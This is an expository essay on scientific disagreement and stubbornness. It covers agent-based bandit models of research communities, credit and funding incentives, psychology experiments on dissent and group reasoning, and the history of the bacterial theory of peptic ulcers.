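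Šešelja and Straßer proposed a fuller set of criteria in *Epistemic Justification in the Context of Pursuit* (2014). They started from the philosopher Laurence BonJour's standards for justified belief: consistency, explanatory power and a dense web of inferences between a theory's parts. Under their criteria, a young theory only has to show promise of meeting these standards, but it must also have a programmatic character, meaning that it gives scientists a way to keep developing it. A theory can meet these criteria even when its rival has much better evidence.

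In *Rational Endorsement* (2018), Will Fleisher argued that inquiry benefits from committed advocates, but that belief is a poor explanation of their commitment where equally competent people disagree. He called this commitment endorsement, and held that more kinds of reasons can justify it than can justify belief. Reasons to believe a theory must bear on whether it is true, but a researcher can also have reason to endorse a theory because too few people are working on it. If Fleisher is right, a scientist who takes up a neglected theory for the good of the field is not being irrational, which removes some of the conflict between individual and group that Mayo-Wilson and colleagues described.

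### Whether to give way when colleagues disagree

Philosophers have more often treated stubbornness as a question about belief. In a standard example, two friends equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly, and each works out the share. One gets 43 dollars and the other 45. At least one of them is wrong, and neither has reason to think it is the other. According to conciliationism, both should become less confident. According to the opposing view, steadfastness, they may keep their opinions.

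Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, argue that scientists are under pressure to do both. Their main case is the dispute in early 2020 between the epidemiologists Neil Ferguson and Johan Giesecke over how deadly COVID-19 was and how much strict measures would help. Cocchiaro and Trpin look for a reason that would justify both men in standing firm, and reject each one they find. Scientists who use different methods can still be equals if they are right about equally often. Even if the evidence permits more than one reasonable opinion, a colleague's disagreement is a sign that one's own may be inaccurate. A scientist who judges a colleague less reliable merely for disagreeing with her could dismiss anyone that way. Ferguson said that most epidemiologists agreed with him, but he may have been thinking of those he knew, who were likely to share his background.

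Yet steadfastness can benefit the community by keeping several lines of research open. Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that both demands are real and that the balance between them depends on the case. Steadfastness is easier to justify when more evidence is on the way, and conciliation when two people have drawn different conclusions from the same data by the same method. They also object that excusing steadfast scientists for the sake of the group lets them ignore a colleague's opinion and overlooks the harm that a mistaken theory can do when governments act on it.

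Distinguishing belief from pursuit resolves much of the puzzle. Cocchiaro and Trpin give the example of two teams who disagree about the cause of a rare disease and would do better to continue with their own lines of inquiry. To do so, the teams need to keep running their experiments, but they don't need to stay confident. Each could admit that the other is just as likely to be right and still continue its own research. The distinction helps less with Ferguson and Giesecke, because the public wanted to know what they believed. Someone who advises a government has to report her actual confidence, whichever theory she works on.

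Justin and colleagues find the same confusion in an argument by the philosophers Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt, who studied the debate over the fossil species *Homo floresiensis*. De Cruz and De Smedt wrote that remaining steadfast can lead scientists to uncover new evidence and examine existing evidence more closely. But both are activities, and a scientist who has suspended judgement can do them too.

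A well-known simulation by Igor Douven has a related weakness. In 2010 he compared steadfast and conciliatory scientists who were trying to estimate an unknown number. In each round a scientist's new estimate was

*α* × (average of her own and similar opinions) + (1 − *α*) × (a noisy measurement)

The steadfast scientists averaged with nobody and had an *α* of 0.5, while the conciliatory ones averaged with colleagues and had an *α* of 0.9. Douven found that the steadfast scientists got fairly close to the truth quickly and then stopped improving, whereas the conciliatory ones were slower but ended up closer.

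Justin and colleagues object that all these scientists gather evidence in the same way, so the model cannot show what disagreement does to inquiry. They also doubt the choice of *α*. A scientist with an *α* of 0.5 gives her latest measurement half the weight, however many she has made before, so her estimate never settles. The formula implies that if she ignored all her colleagues, raising her *α* from 0.5 to 0.9 would make her typical long-run error about 2.5 times smaller. Much of the accuracy that Douven found in conciliatory scientists may therefore not come from conciliation.

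### Modelling beliefs and projects separately

To separate the two, Justin and colleagues added a step to Zollman's model. After updating on the shared results, the scientists tell one another their estimates of each theory's success rate and may revise their own in response.

The steadfast scientists ignore these opinions but still accept everyone's data in full. They are therefore the same as Zollman's ordinary scientists, and far more open-minded than a holdout or one of Gabriel and O'Connor's biased scientists.

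There are two versions of the conciliatory scientist. In one, she replaces her estimate with the average of everyone's estimates. In the other, she keeps her estimate but holds it less firmly, reducing her tally of trials in proportion to the disagreement. Suppose she rates A at 0.500 based on 2,000 trials, and two colleagues rate it at 0.490 and 0.520. The differences add up to 0.03, which Justin and colleagues multiply by 10,000, so she takes 300 trials off her tally. Her estimate is still 0.500, but the next 1,000 trials will make up 37 per cent of her tally instead of 33.

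Justin and colleagues combined these responses with three ways of choosing a project. Myopic scientists, as in Zollman's model, always test the theory they rate higher. Exploring scientists do the same, except that they test the other theory in one round out of 200 on average. Scientists with inertia wait ten rounds before switching, as in Frey and Šešelja's model. The groups had 3 to 12 members on the complete network, and the theories' success rates were 0.501 and 0.500. Justin and colleagues ran each combination 1,000 times, for 10,000 rounds each time, and counted how often the whole group ended up testing the better theory.

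| How scientists choose projects | Effect of conciliation on the group |
| --- | --- |
| Always the theory they rate higher | The group is right much less often |
| The other theory in one round out of 200 | No clear difference |
| Switch after the rival has led for 10 rounds | The group is right less often, though both kinds of group do better than myopic ones |
| Switch after the rival has led for 50 rounds | With ten members, the group is right 93.1 per cent of the time instead of 95.7 |

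Conciliation hurts myopic scientists because it makes them all choose the same theory. The starting tallies in this model could be as high as 250 successes and 250 failures, so differences of opinion could outlast the first results. For example, two scientists might start with priors worth 250 trials each, one rating a theory at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. After 3,000 trials with a success rate of 0.5, their estimates are 0.523 and 0.477. This gap is much larger than the true difference of 0.001 between the theories, and it can easily keep the two on different projects. If they average their estimates, the gap disappears and they both work on the same project.

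Exploring scientists do not need this protection because they keep testing both theories even when everyone agrees. Justin and colleagues chose a low rate of exploration to keep the problem difficult, and groups of most sizes still made mistakes. This is unsurprising, because seven scientists who have all settled on the worse theory would run about 350,000 trials of the better one in 10,000 rounds, and it takes about a million for the difference between the theories to reach twice its standard error. Even so, steadfast belief gave these groups no extra benefit.

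The result supports the idea that a community needs varied work but not stubborn belief. It also shows that stubborn belief can keep the work varied when scientists insist on testing only what they think best. Justin and colleagues caution that exploration is not equally practical in every field. In experimental physics, new equipment may be too expensive for occasional exploration, whereas a cognitive psychologist can often run several lines of research at once. In medicine, it can be unethical to give patients a treatment their doctor thinks is worse.

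### Testing the theory one thinks worse

The exploring scientists follow a rule called epsilon-greedy, which means they test the apparently worse option with probability ε. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) used this rule to question the common view that science works best when institutions let scientists make their own choices. They found that the result is inefficient when scientists choose ε for themselves, and concluded that encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve the outcome.

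O'Connor (2017) summarizes their argument as a free-rider problem, since exploration is a public good. Suppose that seven scientists have settled on B, whose true rate is 0.499, because misleading results led them to rate A at 0.489 when its true rate is 0.500. A scientist who spends one round on A expects to lose 10 successes out of 1,000. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that the results will show A to be better, which would gain each scientist 30 successes over the rest of her career. Her own expected gain is 3 successes, so she stays with B. The expected gain for all seven is 21, so the group would be better off if she tested A. If a colleague ran the test instead, she would expect the same gain of 3 without the loss.

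Economists who model experimentation as a game have found the same tendency to test too little. But they have also found that a person may continue past the point at which she would have quit if she were working alone, if her success would bring the others back to exploring.

Competitors can even explore too much. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models pairs of foraging animals that follow the epsilon-greedy rule. In some environments, both animals explore although a different arrangement would be better. Many of these cases disappear when one animal can send a simple signal that it has reached the distant food. Most of the remaining conflicts are harder to solve because the better arrangement would leave one animal worse off. A scientist may be in that animal's position if her field needs her to work on an unlikely theory.

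Exploration is less wasteful than a permanent holdout, but slower. In the earlier deduction, a community of seven with one holdout for each theory spends a seventh of its tests on the worse theory forever. With an ε of 0.005, it spends only half of one per cent. But if all seven have settled on the wrong theory, their occasional tests produce an average of 35 trials of the better one per round, compared with a holdout's 1,000. Each trial of the worse theory is equally wasteful in both cases. Explorers have the advantage that they can adjust the rate, and nobody has to be committed to the right theory in advance. But a scientist cannot judge from her own success what rate her field needs. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman found that, for many common learning rules, performance in isolation is essentially unrelated to performance in a network.

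### Avoiding crowded theories

Epsilon-greedy scientists explore at random, whatever their colleagues are doing. The philosopher Carlos Santana proposed a more deliberate kind of exploration in a 2021 model. Justin and colleagues note that scientists in this model learn which theories their colleagues are working on rather than what those colleagues believe. Some of the scientists, whom Santana calls mules, lean towards theories that few others have taken up. A mule divides her degree of belief in each theory by a logarithm of the number of researchers already working on it, then works on the theory with the highest score.

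If 20 people work on A and 3 on B, the natural logarithms of those numbers are about 3.0 and 1.1. A mule who gives A a probability of 0.65 and B a probability of 0.30 divides each by its logarithm and gets scores of 0.22 and 0.27, so she works on B although she thinks A is more than twice as likely. If new evidence changes her probabilities to 0.75 and 0.20, the scores become 0.25 and 0.18, and she moves to A. But once one of the three researchers on B has left, B's score rises to 0.29 for the other two, so they stay even if they agree with her about the evidence. B therefore keeps a few researchers even if none of them misjudges its prospects.

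Santana concluded that if stubbornness is valuable in science, it is the kind that includes a willingness to change one's mind. On easier problems, stubbornness made little difference.

Santana argues more broadly that science can get much of the same diversity with less harm. Stubborn scientists who keep contradicting a consensus may damage public trust. Those who hide their real opinion to defend a theory, or talk themselves into believing it, mislead their colleagues. Communities also have other sources of disagreement. Researchers read people they know and attend the same conferences, so they know more about work that resembles their own than about rival programmes. This already keeps their views different to some extent. Santana does not claim that such sources always provide enough diversity, but he thinks anyone who recommends stubbornness should first check how much they provide.

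Under the mules' rule, scientists choose a theory according to how many others are working on it, so they must care about how work is distributed across their whole field. Santana's argument does not remove this weakness, though credit might give scientists a selfish reason to care.

### Paying for exploration with credit

Kitcher's and Strevens's arguments about credit rest on the fact that scientists reward whoever makes a discovery first. An invented example shows how this can lead scientists to divide between rival theories. Ten scientists agree that the popular theory has a 0.75 probability of being right and its rival 0.25. If *n* people work on the right theory, the chance that one of them establishes it is *n*/(*n* + 1), and each of them is equally likely to get the credit.

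| Working on the popular theory | Working on the rival | Chance that the community succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 68.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 83.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 84.4% |
| 6 | 4 | 84.3% |

If all ten scientists work on the theory they believe, they all choose the popular one. Each then has a 6.8 per cent chance of getting the credit, but one who switched to the rival would have a 12.5 per cent chance. Scientists gain by switching until eight work on the popular theory and two on the rival, when each has an 8.3 per cent chance. This division is almost the best for the community, and it doesn't require anyone to believe the rival theory.

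The incentive works here because the popular theory is crowded. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) includes a case with two explorers and two sites, one worth 1 and the other 0.3. If explorers who choose the same site share its value, each gets at least 0.5 at the better site, so both go there. If they get nothing when they meet, each has a reason to try the other site. Each then goes to the better site about 77 per cent of the time, and the expected total value of the sites they visit rises from 1 to 1.07. Credit for priority resembles sharing, since two equally able rivals each have an even chance of coming first, so in a small field it may not be enough to draw anybody to an unpopular theory.

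Larger rewards may not help either. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), the published version of O'Connor's paper, models laboratories that pass on their methods through their students. In this model, more credit did not lead scientists to switch to risky projects. Risky laboratories could spread only if they succeeded often enough to train successors, and many did not. The model does not refute Kitcher and Strevens, because it concerns selection rather than choice. But if most young researchers learn their habits from successful supervisors, a larger reward for the rare success does not help failed risky laboratories pass on their methods.

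Rewarding pioneers can also discourage follow-up work. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) compares a community that protects initial discoveries with one that does not. In a group of seven, its formulas imply that protection increases exploration if the reward for applying knowledge is at least about 4 per cent higher than the reward for research. If it is at least about 20 per cent higher, protection also reduces the use of others' discoveries. More exploration with less follow-up could leave a neglected theory worse off, because one promising result is rarely enough to bring a community back to it.

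### What funding bodies can do

Wu and O'Connor compared modellers' proposals for maintaining diversity and asked which a real community could adopt. They don't recommend promoting stubbornness, though they accept that a little can help and that trying to eliminate confirmation bias might do some harm. They think encouraging either trait is risky, because polarization has sometimes harmed communities' research, and both traits are hard to change anyway.

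Wu and O'Connor prefer to let funding bodies coordinate exploration. A funder could give most of its money to the most promising theories and reserve a small part for others, much as an epsilon-greedy scientist divides her time. Individuals would not have to keep changing projects, because a few laboratories could work permanently on the less promising theories, with long-term grants to protect them when they have few results. This suits fields in which switching is expensive. Because these researchers are less likely to make discoveries, Wu and O'Connor suggest that fairness may require compensating them.

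A funder still has to decide which theories are less promising, and experts often disagree, so Wu and O'Connor also consider lotteries. In a typical scheme, reviewers reject clearly inadequate proposals, perhaps accept a few exceptional ones, and draw lots for the rest. Reviewers tend to prefer safe, familiar projects, so a draw gives unusual ones a better chance. The funder can also weight the lottery in favour of the approaches that experts prefer.

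Protected laboratories and lotteries differ most in small fields. If each grant has a 10 per cent chance of going to an unpopular theory, the theory will almost certainly receive at least one of 100 grants, but it has about a 35 per cent chance of receiving none if there are only ten. A laboratory that loses its staff in a year without a grant may not be there to apply in the next, so keeping a theory alive in a small field probably requires a protected grant.

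Funders' influence also has limits. Businesses pay for about 72 per cent of research and development in the United States, and they have little reason to support a theory for the sake of diversity. In medicine, a clinical trial is ethical only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Funders can meet this condition by supporting doctors who sincerely favour different treatments, but they can no longer do so when hardly anyone favours one of the treatments.

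### Whether doubters will do the work

All these proposals assume that people will work well on a theory they think is probably wrong. The obvious objection is that few will keep this up for years. When an experiment fails, a believer has a reason to check the equipment and try again, whereas a doubter may accept the failure as the result she expected.

Bandit models cannot test this, because in them an option's success rate does not depend on who tries it. If a doubter ran half as many trials as a believer, the community would need twice as long, or two doubters. It would be more serious if she got worse results from each trial. Suppose that a theory succeeds half of the time for someone who solves its practical difficulties, but only 48 per cent of the time for someone who doesn't try to. The doubter would honestly report 480 successes in 1,000 trials, and the theory would look worse the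 longer she worked on it. Her colleagues could become more convinced of the wrong theory than if she had done nothing. A believer can distort the record in the other direction, as the company in Holman and Bruner's model did, so it is not necessarily better for the researcher to believe the theory.

Fleisher's notion of endorsement is partly a reply to this objection. A researcher who endorses a theory is committed to it, and may defend it and organize her work around it while privately thinking it unlikely to be true. She can also stay motivated despite the low odds. Drug developers know that most candidate drugs fail, but they keep going because a success would be valuable. The same is true of the two scientists working on the rival theory in the credit example.

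Another reply is that a community need not ask doubters to do this work if it already has believers. When Wu and O'Connor suggest supporting researchers who favour different treatments, they rely on sincere disagreement and change only who gets the money. This is probably the easiest policy to carry out, but it requires somebody to believe in the neglected theory, and believers are hardest to find when a theory has long been out of favour. It also brings back some stubbornness, since those who still believe after most colleagues have left are likely to respond least to evidence.

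There is some evidence that research organizations pursue projects they do not currently rate highest. Zhuo, in *Exploit or Explore?*, studied how a group of large, publicly funded laboratories divided resources between safe projects and new ones with uncertain prospects. In every laboratory, a rule that adds a bonus for options with little testing fitted the decisions better than one that always picks the apparent best. So real laboratories may be less myopic than Zollman's scientists. But the study covers how resources were allocated, not how hard people worked on the projects or whether they believed in them.

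Disagreement may affect motivation. In lectures on *Scientific Disagreements*, Šešelja (2026) separates its effect on a scientist's attitude to her own theory from its effect on her attitude to her opponent's. A scientist might respond to a capable opponent by taking the rival theory more seriously without working any less hard on her own. Psychologists have compared sincere dissenters with people told to dissent, to test whether people can argue as effectively for an assigned view as for one they hold.

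## Experiments on dissent and one-sided reasoning in groups

A group that wants to be challenged can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, whatever she really thinks. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared appointed dissenters with sincere ones by the number and quality of solutions people came up with. In one version, people didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. In another, they knew she disagreed with the position she had to defend, and in a third, they knew she agreed with it. Sincere dissent did better than all three kinds of devil's advocacy.

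The most surprising comparison is with a devil's advocate who agreed with her assigned position. The others knew she believed what she was arguing, yet she stimulated them less than someone who had dissented unprompted. Being appointed seems to have weakened her influence.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that isolates how a dissenter's sincerity affects listeners. Each participant favoured low compensation in a case and learned on the first ballot that two others agreed with her. In some groups another person, B, argued for high compensation, either because this was B's true opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters wrote all the arguments in advance and used the same ones in both versions, so a sincere B could not argue any better than a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their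 thoughts about the case. According to Nemeth and colleagues, an earlier comparison of the two kinds of dissent found that devil's advocates mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. An interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* suggests this is because "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

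Because the arguments are fixed in advance, such an experiment can show how an audience responds to a doubter, but not whether she would work as hard on a theory as a believer would. In Zollman's model, scientists give 510 successes in 1,000 trials the same weight whoever reports them. A funder who pays a doubter to test a neglected theory could therefore get useful data from her, but perhaps shouldn't expect her to make her colleagues reconsider their views. Even this is uncertain, because a scientist who chooses to spend years on a theory she doubts is not much like someone playing a part for an hour. Fleisher's committed but unconvinced researcher falls somewhere between a sincere dissenter and a devil's advocate.

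Appointed dissent may still be better than none. Reviews of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy and similar techniques improve group decisions, although the benefit might come from the orderly procedure rather than the disagreement. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task to compare devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer.

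### When each member holds part of the evidence

Sincere disagreement can also help a group find out what its members know. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* by asking groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while the other three candidates each had four good and six bad.

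No student saw all of this. Everyone learned the four good points of A, B and D, but the experimenters divided each candidate's six bad points among the three students, two apiece. For C, they divided six of the seven good points in the same way and told everyone the seventh and all the bad ones. Each student therefore saw four good points and two bad ones for A, B and D, but three good and three bad for C. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because people can't tell which choice is best until they combine what they know. In trials beforehand, 87 per cent of students with all the information chose C, but only 11 per cent of those with one member's share did.

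The students memorized their information, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed in their sheets. The experimenters used these preferences to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and each group then talked until it reached a unanimous decision.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
| --- | --- |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
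| They disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

A further 19 groups, whose members all had the complete information, chose C every time.

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong, though the evidence for this is fairly weak, because a difference as large as the one between 7 and 26 per cent would arise by chance about one time in 23. It did not matter whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

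In a bandit problem, by contrast, a holdout for the worse theory tells her colleagues nothing about the better one. In the airline groups, the members between them already remembered the evidence for C, and an argument about any of the candidates could bring it out. Dissent of this kind should help a research field whose relevant results exist but are scattered among people who don't talk to each other. It can't supply results if nobody has run the trials.

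The students who preferred C at the start had no better evidence than anyone else. If they had only counted good and bad points, they would have ranked C last, so they must have given some points more weight than others. They resemble scientists whose strong priors happen to favour the better theory. Such students were also rare. If 11 per cent of students prefer C, only about 30 per cent of groups of three formed at random will include at least one.

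Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed the discussions to find out what dissent had changed. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the information, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. In one group that agreed, the members stopped once they found that their preferences were the same, without exchanging any information. In the statistical analysis, dissent helped mainly by making the discussion more thorough, especially about C. It also made the discussion less one-sided, but this contributed little. Even in the groups that disagreed, students repeated points in favour of their own choice more often than points against it.

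Not all experiments with hidden profiles have found this benefit. In the first, in 1985, Stasser and Titus gave some groups information meant to divide them into two camps. These groups found the best option 12 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for groups whose information all pointed to the same wrong option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this was a poor test because many participants did not form the preferences their information was meant to produce. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and others, groups with one dissenter were right only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for groups in which each of the three members favoured a different option. But there were only three options, so one member of these groups always favoured the right one.

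### One-sided speakers and critical listeners

The airline groups improved even though their members argued one-sidedly. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, described one-sided argument as a normal part of how people reason together. They proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments that persuade others and for judging the arguments others make. Most earlier accounts had treated reasoning as a tool for improving one's own beliefs and decisions, so they could not easily explain why people so often use it to defend what they already think.

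Their explanation starts from the risk of being misled. People learn much of what they know from others, who may be mistaken or dishonest, so listeners judge what they hear by what they already believe and how far they trust the speaker. But if they rejected every surprising claim, they would miss valuable information. A speaker they don't fully trust can still convince them by offering reasons they can check for themselves. Because she wants to convince them, she looks for reasons that support her claim. The listeners want to avoid being misled without missing anything true, so they should be demanding but open to a good argument.

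If this is right, two people who disagree can divide the work. Each searches for arguments on one side only, which is easier than searching on both, and then judges the other's case. A person reasoning alone also searches on one side, but nobody criticizes her arguments, so she tends to become more confident of whatever she believed at the start. The same should happen in a group whose members all agree, because each adds reasons for the shared opinion and nobody challenges them.

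Mercier and Sperber cite evidence for both halves of this account. People asked to defend an opinion in front of an experimenter usually fail to think of objections to it. But when researchers asked mock jurors for a verdict and then presented a different one, nearly all the jurors could find arguments against it. In another experiment, students heard either strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory exam. Those who would have to sit the exam found the strong arguments much more persuasive than the weak ones.

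For the models of stubborn scientists, how people listen matters more than how they argue. Gabriel and O'Connor's scientists are biased listeners who filter what their colleagues tell them. Mercier and Sperber think people are biased mostly in what they say, and expect them to listen fairly well. A community of such people would keep producing arguments for rival theories while remaining open to persuasion.

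Other experiments suggest that people with strong opinions are less fair than that. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people with firm views on the death penalty new information about whether it deters crime, which hardly changed their minds. Taber and Lodge (2006) gave people equally strong arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and found that they moved further towards the side they already favoured. Koehler (1993) and Hergovich and others (2010) found that scientists also rated research more highly when it confirmed what they already believed. Some caution about a surprising result is reasonable, because it is more likely to contain an error, but these ratings make Gabriel and O'Connor's filter look less artificial.

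Some critics object to the evolutionary claim. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have begun as argument, but holds that people then began using it to reflect on problems and make important decisions. This dispute has little bearing on how groups perform today. Evans also agrees that people often construct arguments for conclusions they reached by intuition.

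The theory also has trouble explaining why the older account of reasoning has survived. If discussion among scientists gradually eliminates wrong theories, that account should have disappeared, but it has been popular since the ancient Greeks. Mercier and Sperber (2019) admit that they have no worked-out explanation for its success. They suggest that people argue well but have a poor idea of how well argument works. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argument* provides some support for this. In its six studies, people estimated how well individuals and groups would do on a logic puzzle. Members of the public in three countries, European managers and psychologists of reasoning all underestimated how much discussion would help.

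### The selection task

The puzzle in those studies was the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but turning over the 4 can't test the rule, which allows an even number to have any letter behind it.

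In 1998 Moshman and Geil gave the task to students working alone and to others who discussed it in small groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) compares these results with those of two later experiments, by Maciejovsky and Budescu in 2007 and by Mercier and others in Japan in 2016. Published summaries give slightly different figures for Moshman and Geil's groups, so the table shows a range.

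| Experiment | Correct alone | Correct in groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moshman and Geil | 9% | 70–80% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% |
| Mercier and others | 20% | 63% |

Groups did much better in all three experiments, though not by the same amount. One explanation is that a single member who sees the answer can convince everybody else, a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins". If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, the share of five-person groups with at least one solver is

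1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38

Moshman and Geil's groups did far better than this, so some must have worked out the answer together even though no member had it at the start. If 20 per cent of people can solve the problem alone, the same calculation gives 59 per cent of groups of four and 67 per cent of groups of five at least one solver. The Japanese result falls between these figures, so one solver persuading the rest of the group could explain it.

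A person who sees the answer is usually alone at first, so she must be stubborn enough to hold out until she has explained it. The others are stubborn too, as Mercier and Sperber report that, in the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only once they were thoroughly convinced that their first answer was wrong. This counts against the suggestion that groups simply identify their cleverest member and copy her. Extra effort doesn't seem to explain why people do better in groups either, since paying them to reason well generally has little effect.

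The improvement depends on discussion. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a reasoning problem with a counterintuitive correct answer. The answer spread when participants could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only see one another's answers. Assaad's simulated scientists went wrong for a similar reason when they shared their verdicts without the results behind them. If a holdout only repeats her conclusion, her colleagues have no way to find out that she is right.

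### Groups that share a mistake

Discussion helped less in Massolo and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 239 Argentinian students to judge whether each of eight short arguments was logically valid. Half worked alone and half in groups of three to five. Groups recognized 81 per cent of the valid arguments, compared with 68 per cent for individuals. But they did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. One such argument says that no writers are actresses and some famous women are actresses, so not all writers are famous women. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises could still hold if every writer were a famous woman. Individuals judged such arguments correctly 61 per cent of the time and groups only 50 per cent. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), suggest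 that when everyone finds a conclusion believable, a group has more people looking for ways to support it. Mercier and Sperber would expect this from people who already agree. These groups also resemble the seven scientists who all learned as students that theory A was hopeless, since in both cases the members share a belief that none of them disputes.

Massolo and Traversi conclude that truth wins when arguments concern plain facts, because this pattern matched 79 per cent of the groups' answers. But the pattern also fits the easy cases, in which most members were right to begin with. When only one member had been right on her own, her group gave the correct answer 27 per cent of the time. Some of these members had probably guessed, as there were only two possible answers, and so had no good argument to offer.

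In a second study, the arguments were about abortion, and the majority's first answers predicted the groups' correct answers better than "truth wins" did. Massolo and Traversi suggest, very cautiously, that members may have tried to win others over to their political position instead of the right answer. Their results don't fit this very well, because about 92 per cent of participants supported abortion rights, yet groups were better than individuals at rejecting bad arguments for the side a participant favoured and worse at rejecting bad arguments for the other side. With so few opponents of abortion in the sample, the study provides little evidence about evenly split groups.

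### From discussion groups to bandit problems

All these groups had an advantage that scientists lack, because the experimenters chose problems with a correct answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their participants that one candidate was clearly the best and that the group had to find out which. A student who understands the selection task can also prove her answer to the others in a few minutes. No argument could have proved the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1954, because the necessary evidence did not exist yet. A supporter of the theory needed colleagues who would run more trials, or at least let her run them.

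A direct test of Zollman's claim about stubbornness would have to give groups a bandit problem, show every member all the results and vary how readily members switch options. The group search experiments by Mason and Watts and by Derex and Boyd are closer to the models than any discussion study, but they varied who could see whose work rather than how stubborn people were.

The experiment would need far fewer trials than the millions that Zollman's problem requires. If one option succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, it takes about 200 trials of each before the gap is twice its standard error. Five people who made 50 choices each would have only 250 trials in total, so they could easily settle on the worse option by bad luck. The experimenter could make some of them slow to switch by charging them a fee for each change, to imitate the burden of buying new equipment and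 learning new skills. Another way would be to give them a long record of earlier results that favoured one option, which would imitate a strong prior.

People tend to choose tests that favour their own ideas. In 1978 Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney asked participants to discover the laws of a computer-simulated world. Once participants had a hypothesis, they mostly ran tests that were likely to confirm it. Zollman's scientists also keep working on the theory they favour, but they drop it as soon as its record falls behind. Measuring how long real people keep working on a theory after that point would decide between the models of weak priors, slow switching and permanent holdouts.

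The answer may also depend on what they have to lose. Students in the airline experiment had less than an hour to defend a candidate, and if their group chose correctly, they entered a draw for music vouchers. Everyone in the group stood to gain when a member admitted she had been wrong. A scientist who gives up her theory may lose her grant, her standing in the field and the use of skills that took decades to acquire, while a rival gets the credit.

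## Historical holdouts who were proved right

Some scientists have kept an unpopular theory going for years despite such losses, and a few of them turned out to be right. Historians pick these cases with hindsight, so we can't use them to estimate how often holdouts turn out to be right. The cases can still show what holdouts contributed, whether they believed their theory or merely kept testing it, how they supported themselves, and what changed their colleagues' minds.

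### Peptic ulcers and the wrong stain

In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about four-fifths of whom had stomach or bowel complaints. He found no bacteria living in the stomach lining and concluded that earlier sightings were due to contamination. On the usual account, this ended research on a theory that went back to 1875. Zollman wrote that medicine wasted 30 years on inferior treatment, and he thought more steadfast researchers might have resisted Palmer's conclusion.

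Palmer's mistake was his choice of stain. Pathologists stain tissue to make its parts visible under a microscope. Palmer used haematoxylin and eosin, which show the structure of tissue very well but are unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who discovered the ulcer bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* about 25 years later, used a silver stain.

Zollman thought that a silver stain would have been an odd choice in 1954, because laboratories used it mainly for nerve tissue, and that one could hardly criticize researchers for trusting Palmer. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer argue that Palmer's study was less rigorous than its influence would suggest. Freedberg and Barron, in a 1940 paper that Palmer cited, had reported finding spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed the importance of silver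 staining.

Šešelja and Straßer conclude that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. They think it left what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called "rational scope for dogmatic adherence", because its supporters could have answered the main objections and still had promising research to do. Unlike Zollman, they think too little information flowed in this case, rather than too much. The warning about Palmer's stain had been in print for 14 years when he published.

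The clearest holdout after 1954 was John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He evidently believed in the treatment, and he could test it on his own patients without a research grant. But he could not get his results published, and the Greek authorities rejected the treatment and eventually fined him. Hardly any researchers saw his results, so his persistence could not help the field the way a holdout's persistence does in Zollman's model.

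Warren and Marshall were not holdouts in this sense. Warren, a pathologist, saw the bacteria in a human stomach in 1979, and the theory followed from that observation. Gastroenterologists also had a new reason to be dissatisfied with the acid theory. Speakers at a 1978 meeting of the American Gastroenterological Association reported that reducing acid controlled ulcers but did not cure them.

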